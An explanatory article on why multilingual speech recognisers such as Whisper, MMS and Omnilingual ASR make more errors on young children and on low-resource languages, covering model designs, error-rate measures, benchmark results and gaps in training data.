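# Why multilingual speech recognisers make more errors on children and on low-resource languages

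## How do multilingual speech recognisers work, and how are their errors counted?

An automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, or recogniser, converts recorded speech into text. The first recognisers, built in the mid-twentieth century, handled only digits or a few scripted words. Current ones transcribe ordinary speech, and the largest cover many languages with a single model: 99 for OpenAI's Whisper, 1,107 for Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) and more than 1,600 for Meta's newer Omnilingual ASR. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found Whisper only a fraction of a percentage point behind human transcription services on 25 English recordings. Recognisers make far more errors on young children, on noisy recordings and on low-resource languages, which have little transcribed speech or digital text to train on. A school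 that wants to use a recogniser to score children reading aloud in such a language faces all three problems, because classrooms are often noisy.

Most of the models researchers have tested on children's speech follow one of two designs, published in 2020 and 2022. Newer models score better but reuse the same parts.

### From a recording to frames

The computer stores a two-second recording of someone asking "was kommt als nächstes" (German for "what comes next") as a waveform, a list of 32,000 readings taken at 16,000 per second. One reading is far too short to reveal a speech sound, so the recogniser works with frames, which are short, overlapping slices of the signal. In *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a stack of filters turns each 25-millisecond slice into one list of numbers, and each slice starts 20 milliseconds after the previous one. Two seconds of speech give about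 100 frames. Whisper also uses 20-millisecond spacing, but it first measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, and a later layer halves the number of steps.

An encoder then recomputes each frame using information from the others, because the same sound is pronounced differently depending on the sounds around it. The encoder in all these models is a Transformer, a neural network in which each position in a sequence can use information from every other position. Its output is still about 100 lists of numbers, one per frame. The two designs differ in how they turn these lists into letters.

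### A self-supervised encoder with a CTC output

The wav2vec 2.0 encoder learns mostly from audio without transcripts, an approach called self-supervised pretraining. As it trains, the model builds up a limited set of codes for types of sound. Baevski and colleagues hid about half of the frames in each recording, in stretches averaging 0.3 seconds. For each hidden frame, the model had to pick the right code from 101 candidates, with the 100 wrong ones taken from other hidden frames in the same recording.

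When the researchers used the raw content of the frames as the answer, instead of an entry from the limited inventory, the model solved more of the puzzles (78% against 62%) but made more errors once they had trained it to transcribe. They attribute this to traces of the speaker and the background in the raw frames, which make the puzzles easier and teach the model less about speech. *ASR Error Detection via Audio-Transcript entailment* (2022) describes how HuBERT, a close relative of wav2vec 2.0, gets its codes differently. A separate step sorts the audio into clusters, the model learns to predict the cluster of each hidden stretch, and the two steps alternate.

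A pretrained encoder produces no text. To get text, researchers add a layer that gives each frame a probability for every letter of the alphabet, plus one for a "blank" symbol, and train the model on transcribed speech. The transcript tells them which letters occur but not when. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets round this by adding up every possible way of lining the letters up with the frames. Lavechin, Bergelson and Levy (2026), in *BabAR*, a recogniser of young children's speech sounds, write the quantity that training reduces as

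$$\mathcal{L}_{CTC} = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\log \sum_{A} \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a_t \mid x)$$

Here x is the audio, y the correct text and T the number of frames. A is one way of assigning a symbol to every frame, and a_t is the symbol it assigns to frame t. The sum runs over all the assignments that reduce to y when we merge neighbouring repeats and then delete the blanks.

Suppose the word is "no", the recording has three frames, and the model gives these (invented) probabilities:

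| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Writing the blank as a dash, five assignments reduce to "no":

- n n o: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.147
- n o o: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.196
- n – o: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.147
- – n o: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.042
- n o –: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.056

They add up to 0.588, so the loss is −ln 0.588, or about 0.53. Training adjusts the model to push that sum towards 1 and the loss towards 0.

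In the formula, the probability of a letter at one frame depends on the audio and not on the letters chosen for other frames. The output layer therefore has no separate list of words to draw on, and a CTC model with little transcribed training data spells words as they sound. Baevski and colleagues fine-tuned one on ten minutes of transcribed English audiobooks. Its most common errors included "al" for "all", "wil" for "will", "coud" for "could" and "now" for "know". Double letters are also hard for CTC because it merges the two l's of "all" into one unless a blank separates them. The model got 40.2% of words wrong on clean test recordings. Adding a language model, a separate program that rates how likely a string of words is, cut this to 4.8%. So the encoder had learned most of the sounds but lacked spelling and vocabulary. A low-resource language may not have enough digital text to train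 a good language model, which makes these errors harder to fix.

MMS has the same design on a larger scale. In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023) put a single output layer on a wav2vec 2.0 encoder with one billion parameters. They usually added a language model when they compared MMS with other systems.

### An encoder-decoder trained on transcribed audio

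Radford and colleagues trained Whisper's encoder and decoder together, without self-supervised pretraining, on 680,000 hours of web audio that already had transcripts. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) classes this as weak supervision because nobody guarantees that the transcripts are accurate, and the method relies instead on their number and variety.

The decoder writes the text one piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of a word:

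$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

The decoder predicts each piece of text from the audio and everything written so far, so Radford and colleagues call it an "audio-conditional language model". A few control markers come before the text and give the language, the task (transcribing, or translating into English) and whether to include timestamps.

This makes Whisper better at resolving unclear sounds from context, but it also lets the decoder write text that the audio does not support. In the extreme case, called a hallucination, the whole output is unrelated to the recording. Many web transcripts name the speaker, so during development Whisper tended to add speakers' names, which were plausible but almost always wrong. The researchers corrected this by briefly training it further on transcripts without names.

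Radford and colleagues left open how much of Whisper's accuracy comes from the decoder. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this directly, because it compares CTC output with a decoder on the same wav2vec 2.0 encoder. On FLEURS, a benchmark of read sentences, the largest CTC model got 7.3% of characters wrong on average over 81 languages, and the version with a decoder got 5.6% wrong. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, the figures were 13.8% and 6.4% over 76 languages. Some of that gap has little to do with recognising sounds, because the CTC models often wrote in the wrong script, while the decoder versions received a code for the language and its script.

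For 32 languages that the researchers had kept out of training, the order reversed, with CTC getting 26.3% of characters wrong and the decoder 31.0%. This may be because a decoder's knowledge of text helps in languages it has seen but misleads it in others. When the researchers trained a decoder to use examples and gave it ten transcribed recordings from the new language along with the audio, its error rate fell to 14.4%.

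A third design, the transducer, falls between the two. It still processes the audio in order, but it has a small language model built in. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a transducer, Nvidia's Parakeet, alongside Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on Dutch children's speech.

### Fine-tuning, unadapted use and many languages

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of transcribed recordings. The literature uses the term for two stages. The makers of a CTC model must fine-tune it before it can output text, and a user can then fine-tune the released model again on other recordings, such as those of Dutch children. An unadapted model is used as released, without extra training on the target speakers or language; many papers call this "zero-shot" use. Lathouwers and colleagues, for example, ran Whisper's large model unadapted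 as their baseline and compared it with three sizes of Whisper that they had fine-tuned on Dutch child speech.

Radford and colleagues were wary of fine-tuning because a model can learn quirks of one dataset. They compared Whisper, without fine-tuning, with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks. Both got 2.7% of words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings. Across thirteen other English test sets, Whisper's error rate averaged 12.8% and the wav2vec 2.0 model's averaged 29.3%. A low error rate on one test set is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on another. The gap can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because the two models also differ in design and amount of training data.

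One model can serve many languages because languages share many of their sounds. Conneau, Baevski and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning for Speech Recognition* with XLSR, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0. They pretrained one model on 1,350 hours of English and another on 1,350 hours spread over eleven languages including English, then fine-tuned each on one hour of speech in each of ten languages. The English-only model got 17.9% of speech sounds wrong and the multilingual one 13.6%. Since the pretraining hours were equal, the variety of languages must account for the difference.

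Languages with little pretraining audio gained most from the shared model. Swedish had only three hours, and its error rate fell from 63.6% with a Swedish-only model to 20.7% with the shared one. But the shared model raised the error rate for French, which had 353 hours, from 10.4% to 14.2%.

Sharing parameters across languages has another drawback, which grows with the number of languages. When Pratap and colleagues went from 61 languages to 1,107 while sharing every parameter, the average share of wrong characters on the FLEURS languages rose by 5.1 percentage points, mainly because the model confused languages with one another. The rise was 0.4 points when they gave each language its own output layer and its own adapter, a small set of extra layers that adds about 2% to the model's size. Adapters can also be used to add a language later. *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB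 2.0 Challenge* (2025) describes training new adapters for MMS in several languages, including Amis and Sinhala.

### Counting the errors

Scoring needs a reference, usually a person's transcript of what the speaker said. A program lines the recogniser's output up with the reference in the way that takes the fewest changes. It then counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N). The result is the word error rate:

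$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Character error rate (CER) applies the same calculation to characters, and phoneme error rate (PER) applies it to phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another.

The German question from earlier is a real test sentence. Keren and colleagues report what three of their models made of it after training without any German:

| Model | Output | Word errors | WER | Character errors | CER |
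|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | vas comt als nekstes | 3 of 4 | 75% | 6 of 22 | 27% |
| Decoder | vas komt als nekstes | 3 of 4 | 75% | 5 of 22 | 23% |
| Decoder with German examples | was komt als nächstes | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1 of 22 | 5% |

In the CTC output, "vas" has one wrong letter. "Comt" has c for k and lacks an m. "Nekstes" has e for ä and k for c, and lacks the h. That makes six edits in 22 characters, counting the three spaces, or a CER of 27%. Without the spaces the CER would be 32%, so it helps to check whether a paper counts them. The plain decoder gets one more letter of "kommt" right, but its WER stays the same because "komt" is still a wrong word. A German reader could understand any of the three sentences, so a WER of 75% makes them seem less readable than they are.

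PER ignores spelling. A model that outputs the three phonemes in "could" scores 0%, whereas the CTC model's "coud" counted as a wrong word. But PER depends on how finely the scorers divide up the sounds. Lavechin and colleagues reduced 967 categories in their transcripts of children to 57 before scoring, while Baevski and colleagues used 39 for adult English. PERs based on different sets of categories are not directly comparable.

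A small error can raise WER more in agglutinative languages, which build long words out of many parts. Turkish "evlerimizden" means "from our houses": *ev* (house), *ler* (plural), *imiz* (our), *den* (from). If a recogniser writes "evlerimisden", one letter out of twelve is wrong, a CER of 8%, but the only word is wrong, a WER of 100%. A similar one-letter error in English, "from our houzes", gives a CER of 7% and a WER of 33%. Two recognisers that seem equally good can therefore have very different WERs. Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao and Burmese are written without spaces between words, so Radford and colleagues counted character errors for them instead.

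Reading tests often ask for a single word, and the WER for a single word cannot fall between 0% and 100%. If the child reads "cat" and the recogniser writes "cat", the WER is 0%. If it writes "cap" (one substitution) or nothing (one deletion), the WER is 100%. If it writes "the cat sat", the WER is 200% even though the right word is there, because the two extra words count as two insertions against a one-word reference. Lathouwers and colleagues also report an utterance error rate, the share of recordings with at least one error. This is easier to read for single words because it cannot exceed 100%.

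Only insertions can push WER above 100%, because substitutions and deletions together can never outnumber the words in the reference. This happens in published results and not only with single words. On Bengali recordings from Common Voice, Whisper's medium model had a WER of 124.7%, which implies at least 25 surplus words for every 100 in the reference. (The scoring rules exaggerate the oddity a little: they replace combining marks with spaces, and Bengali writes many of its vowels with such marks, so some of these "words" are fragments.)

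Since WER has no upper limit, a few languages with very high error rates can dominate an average. Pratap and colleagues compared MMS with Whisper on 54 languages and found an average error rate of 18.7% for MMS and 44.3% for Whisper, but MMS had the lower error rate on only 31 of the 54.

Scores also depend on how researchers tidy the text before comparing it. Without tidying, WER counts "you're" and "you are" as different, as it does "$10000" and "ten thousand dollars". Radford and colleagues wrote a program to remove such differences in English, and on some datasets it cut the WER by up to half without any change to the model. The program also deletes "um" and "uh", which is reasonable for captions, but a teacher judging how fluently a child reads listens partly for hesitations.

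## How large is the accuracy gap?

On English test recordings, the best recognisers get about 6 to 7% of adults' words wrong. Published error rates for preschool children range from 15% to 76%, and differences between the recordings explain much of that range. Without adaptation, the largest Omnilingual CTC model got about 32% of words wrong in adults' conversations in African languages, with rates from 8% in Swahili to 56% in Fulani. Researchers have mostly measured error rates for children and for low-resource languages separately.

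### Children speaking English

The starkest comparison is a June 2025 benchmark in DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning*, the project page of a company that runs data-science competitions. It puts three figures side by side, each with a different origin:

| WER | Who or what transcribed | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7% | Leading systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking | Adult speech |
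| 8–10% | Professional human transcribers | Recordings from Radford and colleagues' Whisper paper |
| 40–76% | Whisper and KidWhisper | Three sets of preschool speech: JIBO Kids, Ellis Weismer and Cameron |

The adult figure of 6–7% and the child figure of 40–76% differ in more than the speakers' age. The adult figure comes from the top-ranked systems, while the child figure comes from Whisper and KidWhisper, a version of Whisper fine-tuned on a small amount of child speech. The recordings also differ. *The JIBO Kids Corpus* (Shankar, Afshan and colleagues, 2024) contains recordings of children talking to a robot in classrooms, and its project page lists classroom noise, several people talking at once and distant microphones. Adult speech would also be hard to transcribe in those conditions. The figure for human listeners comes from other recordings, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many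 of the preschoolers' words a careful listener would miss.

Running one model on every recording removes the first problem. Jain and colleagues did this in 2023 with a large Whisper model, and The Learning Agency's *How Speech Recognition Systems Struggle With Children's Voices* reproduces their results. Before fine-tuning, the model had a WER of 5% on adults, 7% on American children reading aloud, 25% on American children talking to a virtual science tutor and 74% on a set of British children. The gap could therefore be as small as two points when children read aloud. The 74% probably reflects a peculiarity of that dataset, because fine-tuning reduced it to 3%.

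A better comparison has children and adults in the same recording. Ashvin, Lahiri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models for ASR on Child-Adult Conversations*, used 165 autism-assessment sessions in which a clinician interviews a child aged between 3 and 13. They had about eight hours of child speech and nine of adult speech, and ran several unadapted models on both:

| Model | Child WER | Adult WER | Gap in points |
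|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 55.8% | 26.0% | 29.8 |
| Whisper medium | 58.5% | 27.8% | 30.7 |
| Whisper base | 77.2% | 39.9% | 37.3 |
| HuBERT large | 83.5% | 52.0% | 31.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 92.6% | 67.0% | 25.6 |

The paper's abstract puts the gap at 15 to 20 points, but its results show 26 to 37. Whisper's best model got 26% of the clinicians' words wrong, about four times the leaderboard figure, so spontaneous conversation and the recording conditions add many errors even for adults.

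Even this 30-point gap is only partly due to age. The children spoke in shorter utterances than the clinicians, and Whisper did worst on utterances of one or two words. All but one of the children also had a diagnosis, most often autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so the result may not apply to other children. Fine-tuning Whisper on part of the data widened the gap from 28 points to 33 on sessions kept out of training, because adult WER fell from 26.5% to about 13% while child WER fell only from 54.0% to about 46%.

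*ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad benchmark. It combines 17 datasets and more than 20 tasks, covering heartbeats, breathing, cries, babbling and speech from birth to school age. Only two of the datasets, both in English, test word transcription. One is My Science Tutor (MyST), which contains 393 hours of pupils in grades three to five talking to a virtual tutor. The other consists of autism assessments of 180 children, whose average age was eight and a half.

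Feng and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each dataset before testing it, so these are not unadapted scores:

| Fine-tuned model | WER on MyST | WER on autism assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 14.8% | 40.2% |
| Parakeet | 15.8% | 45.6% |
| Whisper small | 15.9% | 59.9% |
| WavLM large | 16.6% | 59.3% |
| Whisper base | 17.0% | 55.9% |

The best and worst models differ by only about two points on MyST but by almost 20 on the assessments, where even the best model gets two words in five wrong. ChildVox measures how hard children's speech is for the models, but it has no matching adult recordings, so it can't measure the accuracy gap between children and adults.

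WER also doesn't distinguish between very different failures. In a separate test on a smaller sample, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3, a language model that accepts audio. The model sometimes summarised speech instead of transcribing it. When one child explained that an electromagnet couldn't work without electricity, the model wrote "The electromagnet is not working."

Scores on MyST vary between papers, partly because researchers prepare it differently. Feng and colleagues kept all the recordings, whereas some earlier researchers dropped those that Whisper had transcribed badly, which makes the remaining ones easier. In *TICL* (2025), Phi-4-MM, a general-purpose model that accepts speech, had a WER of 12.8% on MyST with no fine-tuning or examples. That is lower than any fine-tuned model in the table above, but the results are not directly comparable because *TICL* preprocessed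 the recordings and ChildVox did not filter them. On three other sets of children's speech, the same unadapted model scored between 14.4% and 20.1%.

Some preschool results show almost no gap. The survey *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a study by Sun and colleagues in which teachers and children in US preschool classrooms wore microphones. A system built around Whisper got 14.7% of the adults' words wrong and 15.0% of the children's. On another set of preschool recordings, BabyView, it got 12% wrong for adults and 18% for children aged three to five, though the child figure comes from only 877 utterances.

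These figures are hard to reconcile with 40–76% unless the recordings make a large difference. A worn microphone picks up far more of the wearer's voice than one across the room, which would help recognition. But Sun and colleagues' corpus is private, so other researchers can't easily check what else made its speech easier to recognise.

Results from a 2026 competition also suggest that recording conditions affect accuracy. The winner, Kotaro Watanabe, ran Parakeet unadapted on the organisers' test recordings of children and reports a WER of 32.0% on the main test set and 56.8% on the noisy classroom set (Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz, *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*).

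Error rates also differ between younger and older children. DrivenData's own Pasketti model, trained on 372 hours of child speech, still got 31% of words wrong at ages three to four, compared with 11% at five to seven. A single error rate that combines these ages is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a nursery class.

### Adults speaking low-resource languages

Elmadany, Kwon and colleagues (2025) carried out the widest survey of African languages in *Voice of a Continent*. They assembled a benchmark, SimbaBench, from public recordings and ran released models on 56 test sets covering 46 languages. Average WER was 75.9% for MMS, 146.7% for Meta's SeamlessM4T and 611.9% for Whisper large-v3.

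Whisper's average WER of 611.9% comes mostly from languages it doesn't support, since it supports only nine of the African languages in the study. Its WER was 1,405% on one set of recordings in Xhosa, which it doesn't support, and 82% on Swahili, which it does. MMS supports many more of the languages, so its results are a better guide to what a released model could do.

MMS itself varied enormously with the recordings, even within one language:

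| Language | Recordings | MMS WER |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Common Voice, read aloud | 25.7% |
| Zulu | NCHLT, read aloud, broadband audio | 31.3% |
| Zulu | Lwazi, read aloud over the telephone | 70.1% |
| Wolof | ALFFA, read aloud | 43.6% |
| Wolof | Kallaama, spontaneous talk about farming | 101.1% |

Both Zulu sets are read speech, so spontaneity can't explain the 39-point gap between them. The telephone line is the most likely cause, although the prompts and speakers also differ. The large gap in Wolof may not be due to spontaneous speech alone. All nine systems had error rates above 100% on the Kallaama recordings, including five that Elmadany and colleagues had fine-tuned, so faulty transcripts or badly cut recordings may be part of the reason.

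Newer models do much better. Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriVox-v2*, tested the Omnilingual CTC models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all unadapted, on 14 African languages. They compared an older collection, mostly read aloud, with new conversational recordings that include podcasts and interviews. These are the results for six of the languages and the average of all 14:

| Language | Omnilingual 7B, mostly read | Omnilingual 7B, conversation | Gemini 3 Flash, mostly read | Gemini 3 Flash, conversation |
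|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 14.0% | 7.8% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| Kinyarwanda | 22.2% | 10.4% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Zulu | 21.4% | 20.2% | 23.2% | 23.7% |
| Yoruba | 23.2% | 36.1% | 26.1% | 29.6% |
| Hausa | 25.0% | 50.2% | 27.3% | 26.9% |
| Fulani | 34.9% | 55.7% | 51.2% | 72.9% |
| Average of 14 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 36.8% | 32.1% |

Omnilingual did worse on conversation than on reading in eight of the 14 languages, as one would expect. It did better on conversation in the other six, including Swahili and Kinyarwanda. Awobade and colleagues think this is probably because the models had trained on some of the test recordings or on very similar ones. If so, the error rate for Swahili would be higher than 7.8% with a new group of speakers.

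The conversational scores may also overstate the models' accuracy because of how the test data was filtered. For two of its sources, the team looked for recordings on which its best model did unusually badly, listened to them, and removed those with bad audio or mismatched transcripts. This removed about 10% of the recordings. Removing mismatched transcripts is reasonable, but recognisers also have to handle bad audio in real use.

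Sahara-v2 had the lowest average in the study, 23.8% on conversation. Intron Health, where all three researchers work, tuned the model for African languages. The researchers ran every model under the same conditions, but an outside replication would be useful.

A much lower figure for Swahili has attracted attention. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Continued Pretraining for Low-Resource Swahili ASR*, report a WER of 3.24%, better than the leaderboard figure for adult English. They started from w2v-BERT 2.0, an encoder pretrained on 4.5 million hours of audio in 104 languages, Swahili among them, and adapted it in three steps:

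1. They fine-tuned it on transcribed clips from Common Voice and had it transcribe Swahili audio that had no transcripts.
2. They kept the transcripts in which the model's confidence exceeded 75% and trained on those as if they were correct.
3. They fine-tuned the result on 20,000 transcribed Common Voice clips, about 11 hours.

The test used 1,000 other Common Voice clips, so the 3.24% is for an adapted model on the same kind of read sentences it had trained on. The AfriVox-v2 and SimbaBench figures above are for unadapted models. Mutisya and Mugane kept the test speakers out of training but don't mention doing the same for the sentences, and a sentence is easier to transcribe if the model has already seen it in training.

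The comparison model, fine-tuned on 28 hours of speech without the extra audio, had a word error rate of 17.7%. That is a weak baseline, since the paper cites earlier fine-tuned systems with error rates between 8% and 12%. The extra audio probably helps less than the fall from 17.7% to 3.24% suggests.

Other attempts with the same encoder were less successful. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that funds work on African-language technology, reports 9.7% for Swahili after fine-tuning on 200 hours and 8.8% after 400. It reports 16.3% for Zulu with 250 hours and 25.2% for Kikuyu with about 140. For Fulani, where the training data were noisy, the encoder's best result was 57%, worse than the 40% from MMS. Swahili is one of the easier cases, so a good result there is weak evidence about other languages.

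### Young children speaking low-resource languages

None of these benchmarks measures accuracy on children speaking low-resource languages, which a school teaching in such a language would need to know. DrivenData's work and the word-recognition tests in ChildVox are on English. SimbaBench and AfriVox-v2 report no separate results for children. TinyVox, a collection of more than 500,000 children's vocalisations that ChildVox draws on, covers only English, French, Portuguese, German and Spanish.

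*Arabic Little STT* (2025), one of the few tests outside the well-studied European languages, ran unadapted Whisper models on Arabic-speaking children. The best model, large-v3, had a WER of 66%. The study also gives adult scores for an earlier large model, which had a WER of 82% on the children, 56% on adults from Common Voice and 18% on adults from FLEURS. The gap is therefore 26 or 64 percentage points, depending on the adult dataset, and neither comparison holds the recording conditions constant. Arabic also has far more digital text than most African languages, so it is only a partial stand-in for them.

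Combining the separate gaps for children and for low-resource languages doesn't give a reliable estimate either. Suppose a model gets 32% of adults' words wrong in some language. If its error rate is 30 points higher for children, as in the autism assessments, it gets 62% of their words wrong. If the rate is twice as high, which fits the same data about as well, it gets 64% wrong. But if the difference is as small as in the preschools where everyone wore a microphone, the rate stays near 32%.

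The small studies of children in low- and middle-income countries don't settle this. For example, the WER for Ghanaian pupils reading aloud was about 10%, but they were reading in English.

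## What speech did these models learn from, and which languages did it leave out?

XLSR-53, the 53-language version of XLSR, learned mostly from read speech, meaning people reading a text aloud. Whisper learned from web audio of every kind, and the newest models learned from data that includes thousands of hours of spontaneous speech.

| Training set | Hours | Languages | Transcribed? | Where the audio comes from |
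|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR-53 (2020) | 56,000 | 53 | No | Audiobooks, volunteers reading sentences, telephone conversations |
| Whisper (2022) | 680,000 | 97 | Yes | Web audio |
| MMS encoder (2023) | 491,000 | 1,406 | No | European Parliament, religious readings, audiobooks, smaller collections |
| mHuBERT-147 (2024) | 90,430 | 147 | No | 16 openly licensed datasets |
| Omnilingual encoder (2025) | 4.3 million | 1,239 identified | No | Public datasets and Meta's internal collections |
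| Omnilingual recognisers (2025) | 120,710 | 1,690 | Yes | The same kinds of source, plus newly commissioned speech |
| Bambara models (2026) | 612 | 1 | Yes | Spontaneous speech recorded in the field |

The figures for mHuBERT-147, a multilingual HuBERT, come from *An End-to-End Approach for Child Reading Assessment in the Xhosa Language* (Chevtchenko, Navas and colleagues, 2025), which used the model to mark South African children reading letters and words. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2026) describes the Bambara models, which are very small and serve only that West African language. Keren and colleagues give a total of 120,710 transcribed hours for Omnilingual, but the components they list add up to 177,700, so the total should be treated with some caution.

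In XLSR-53's training data, the speaking style depends on the language. About 50,700 hours are audiobooks in eight European languages. Another 3,600 come from Common Voice, and 1,700 are telephone conversations in 17 languages from the BABEL collection. The telephone conversations make up 3% of the audio but were the model's only source of Zulu.

MMS is similarly uneven. By Pratap and colleagues' count, 371,000 of the encoder's 491,000 hours come from the European Parliament and cover just 23 languages. Religious readings make up about 55,000 hours but cover 1,362 languages, and they are the encoder's only data for most of these. The transcribed readings have only a handful of speakers per language, according to Keren and colleagues, and the recordings are of high quality.

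Whisper's training audio is more varied but mostly English. Radford and colleagues report 117,000 hours of transcribed speech in 96 other languages and 125,000 hours of speech paired with English translations. The remaining hours, about 438,000, are English.

For Omnilingual ASR, Keren and colleagues paid for new recordings in languages with little or no existing data, aiming for ten speakers per language and an hour from each. Participants answered questions rather than reading a text, and they could go off topic. One question was whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. The team collected 3,350 hours in 348 languages, averaging just under ten hours per language.

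There is some evidence that a match in speaking style matters. On Multilingual LibriSpeech, a set of audiobooks, unadapted Whisper had a WER of 7.3%, against 10.9% for a fine-tuned XLS-R, the successor to XLSR-53. On VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings, XLS-R did better, with 10.6% against Whisper's 13.6%. Radford and colleagues suspect that this is because VoxPopuli was a major source of other models' pretraining audio. VoxPopuli also has about ten times as much transcribed speech for fine-tuning as Multilingual LibriSpeech, so pretraining may explain only part of the reversal.

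Speakers' ages are harder to establish. Radford and colleagues divide their audio by language and task, and Keren and colleagues divide theirs by source and language, but neither breakdown shows how many hours come from children. Audiobooks, parliamentary debates and religious readings are nearly all adult speech, so children's share of the training audio for XLSR-53 and MMS is probably tiny. Web audio may contain more children, but Whisper's training set includes only recordings that came with transcripts, and home videos rarely have them.

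### How languages drop out

Some languages were missing from Whisper because of a tool that Radford and colleagues used to prepare the data. The tool checked that the speech and transcript of each web recording were in the same language. They built it with VoxLingua107, an existing dataset of 107 languages, and took Whisper's 99 language codes from the same dataset. A language without a code could not appear in the training set under its own name. isiXhosa, which has about eight million native speakers in South Africa, has no code.

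The program also mistook some English speech for Welsh. Whisper's data appeared to include 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French or Spanish, but Radford and colleagues found that most of it was English audio with English captions.

A recogniser also needs a way to write the language down. Keren and colleagues included only languages with an established writing system that the community uses often and understands. They note that ScriptSource, a reference site on writing systems, has too little information about the scripts of 2,586 languages. Those languages may well have a written form, but text in them is hard to find.

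Even where a language has a script, few people may be able to transcribe it. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025) describes this problem for Bambara, which has many speakers but few who can read and write it. According to the same paper, most African languages with a writing system are worse off, with no standard spelling and perhaps only parts of the Bible in print. This helps explain why MMS depends on religious readings, which are often the only long texts with matching recordings.

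Keren and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they commissioned recordings. Some native speakers weren't comfortable writing their language, and some lived where devices were scarce or didn't support the script. In these cases, typists transcribed the recordings, or one person wrote the transcript by hand and another typed it up, and each extra person made errors more likely.

A language can also appear on the list without really being covered. Keren and colleagues had a second contractor check samples of the commissioned data for 206 languages, and the contractor found wrong language codes in 20 of them. The checks showed that accurate data is hard to collect for Arabic and Fulani, which each have many varieties. Mislabelled data could be one reason for Omnilingual's 56% WER on Fulani conversation, though nobody has tested this.

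### How much do more hours help?

Radford and colleagues compared each language's WER on FLEURS with the number of hours of transcribed audio Whisper had for it. On logarithmic scales the languages fall close to a straight line. The squared correlation is 0.83, so differences in hours account for 83% of the variation in (log) error rate. WER halves for every 16-fold increase in hours, which is the same as

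$$\text{WER} \propto h^{-1/4}$$

where h is the number of hours, since 16 to the power of −1/4 is one half. Take a language with 10 hours and a WER of 80%. By this rule it would need 160 hours to reach 40%, 2,560 to reach 20% and about 41,000 to reach 10%. That last figure is more than a third of all the non-English speech that Whisper learned to transcribe.

The rule compares different languages, so it can't show how much an extra hour would help any one of them. Languages with plenty of web audio tend to have other advantages too, such as settled spelling and well-documented relatives. A second experiment by Radford and colleagues gets closer to the effect of hours alone. They trained models of the same size on fractions of the full dataset:

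| Total training hours | English WER | Multilingual WER |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

More data reduces errors, and it continued to help the other languages after English had almost stopped improving. But the last 12.5-fold increase cut the multilingual WER from 36% to only 29%, rather than the roughly 19% expected from the rule. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small or trained too briefly to make full use of the data, or that more data of this kind may bring little further improvement.

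The model did worse on several languages than expected from their hours of training speech, among them Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean. All four have their own scripts and are only distantly related to the Indo-European languages that make up most of the training data. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model may have had less help from related languages, split these scripts into pieces poorly, or learned from worse transcripts, but they didn't test these causes separately.

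Whisper's large-v2 model had a WER of 17.5% on Tamil, 37.0% on Kannada, 99.0% on Telugu and 100.7% on Malayalam. These four languages of southern India each have their own script, but all belong to the Dravidian family, so distance from the Indo-European languages can't explain the differences in WER.

Later models try to get more out of scarce recordings. If a model draws its training examples in proportion to the hours available, it rarely meets a small language. When Keren and colleagues pretrained their encoder, they chose examples from each source with probability

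$$p_l \propto \left(\frac{n_l}{N}\right)^{0.5}$$

where n_l is the number of hours in language l and N is the total for that source. Suppose a source has 10,000 hours of French and 100 of Wolof. Wolof makes up 1% of the audio, but after taking square roots the ratio falls from 100:1 to 10:1, so 9% of the examples are in Wolof. The model meets each hour of Wolof about ten times as often as each hour of French. The repetition adds no new speakers or topics, which is why the commissioned recordings were still necessary.

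This sampling method alone doesn't explain why Omnilingual makes fewer errors than Whisper in African languages, because the two also differ in size, design and training data.

### How missing data becomes a wrong word

An encoder learns to separate two sounds if doing so helps with its training task. Whisper was trained to produce the right transcript, so separating two sounds helped only where the difference changed the text. isiXhosa has several click consonants, written with the letters c, q and x, that distinguish one word from another. None of Whisper's transcribed training speech was in isiXhosa or a closely related language, so confusing two clicks added little or nothing to its training error.

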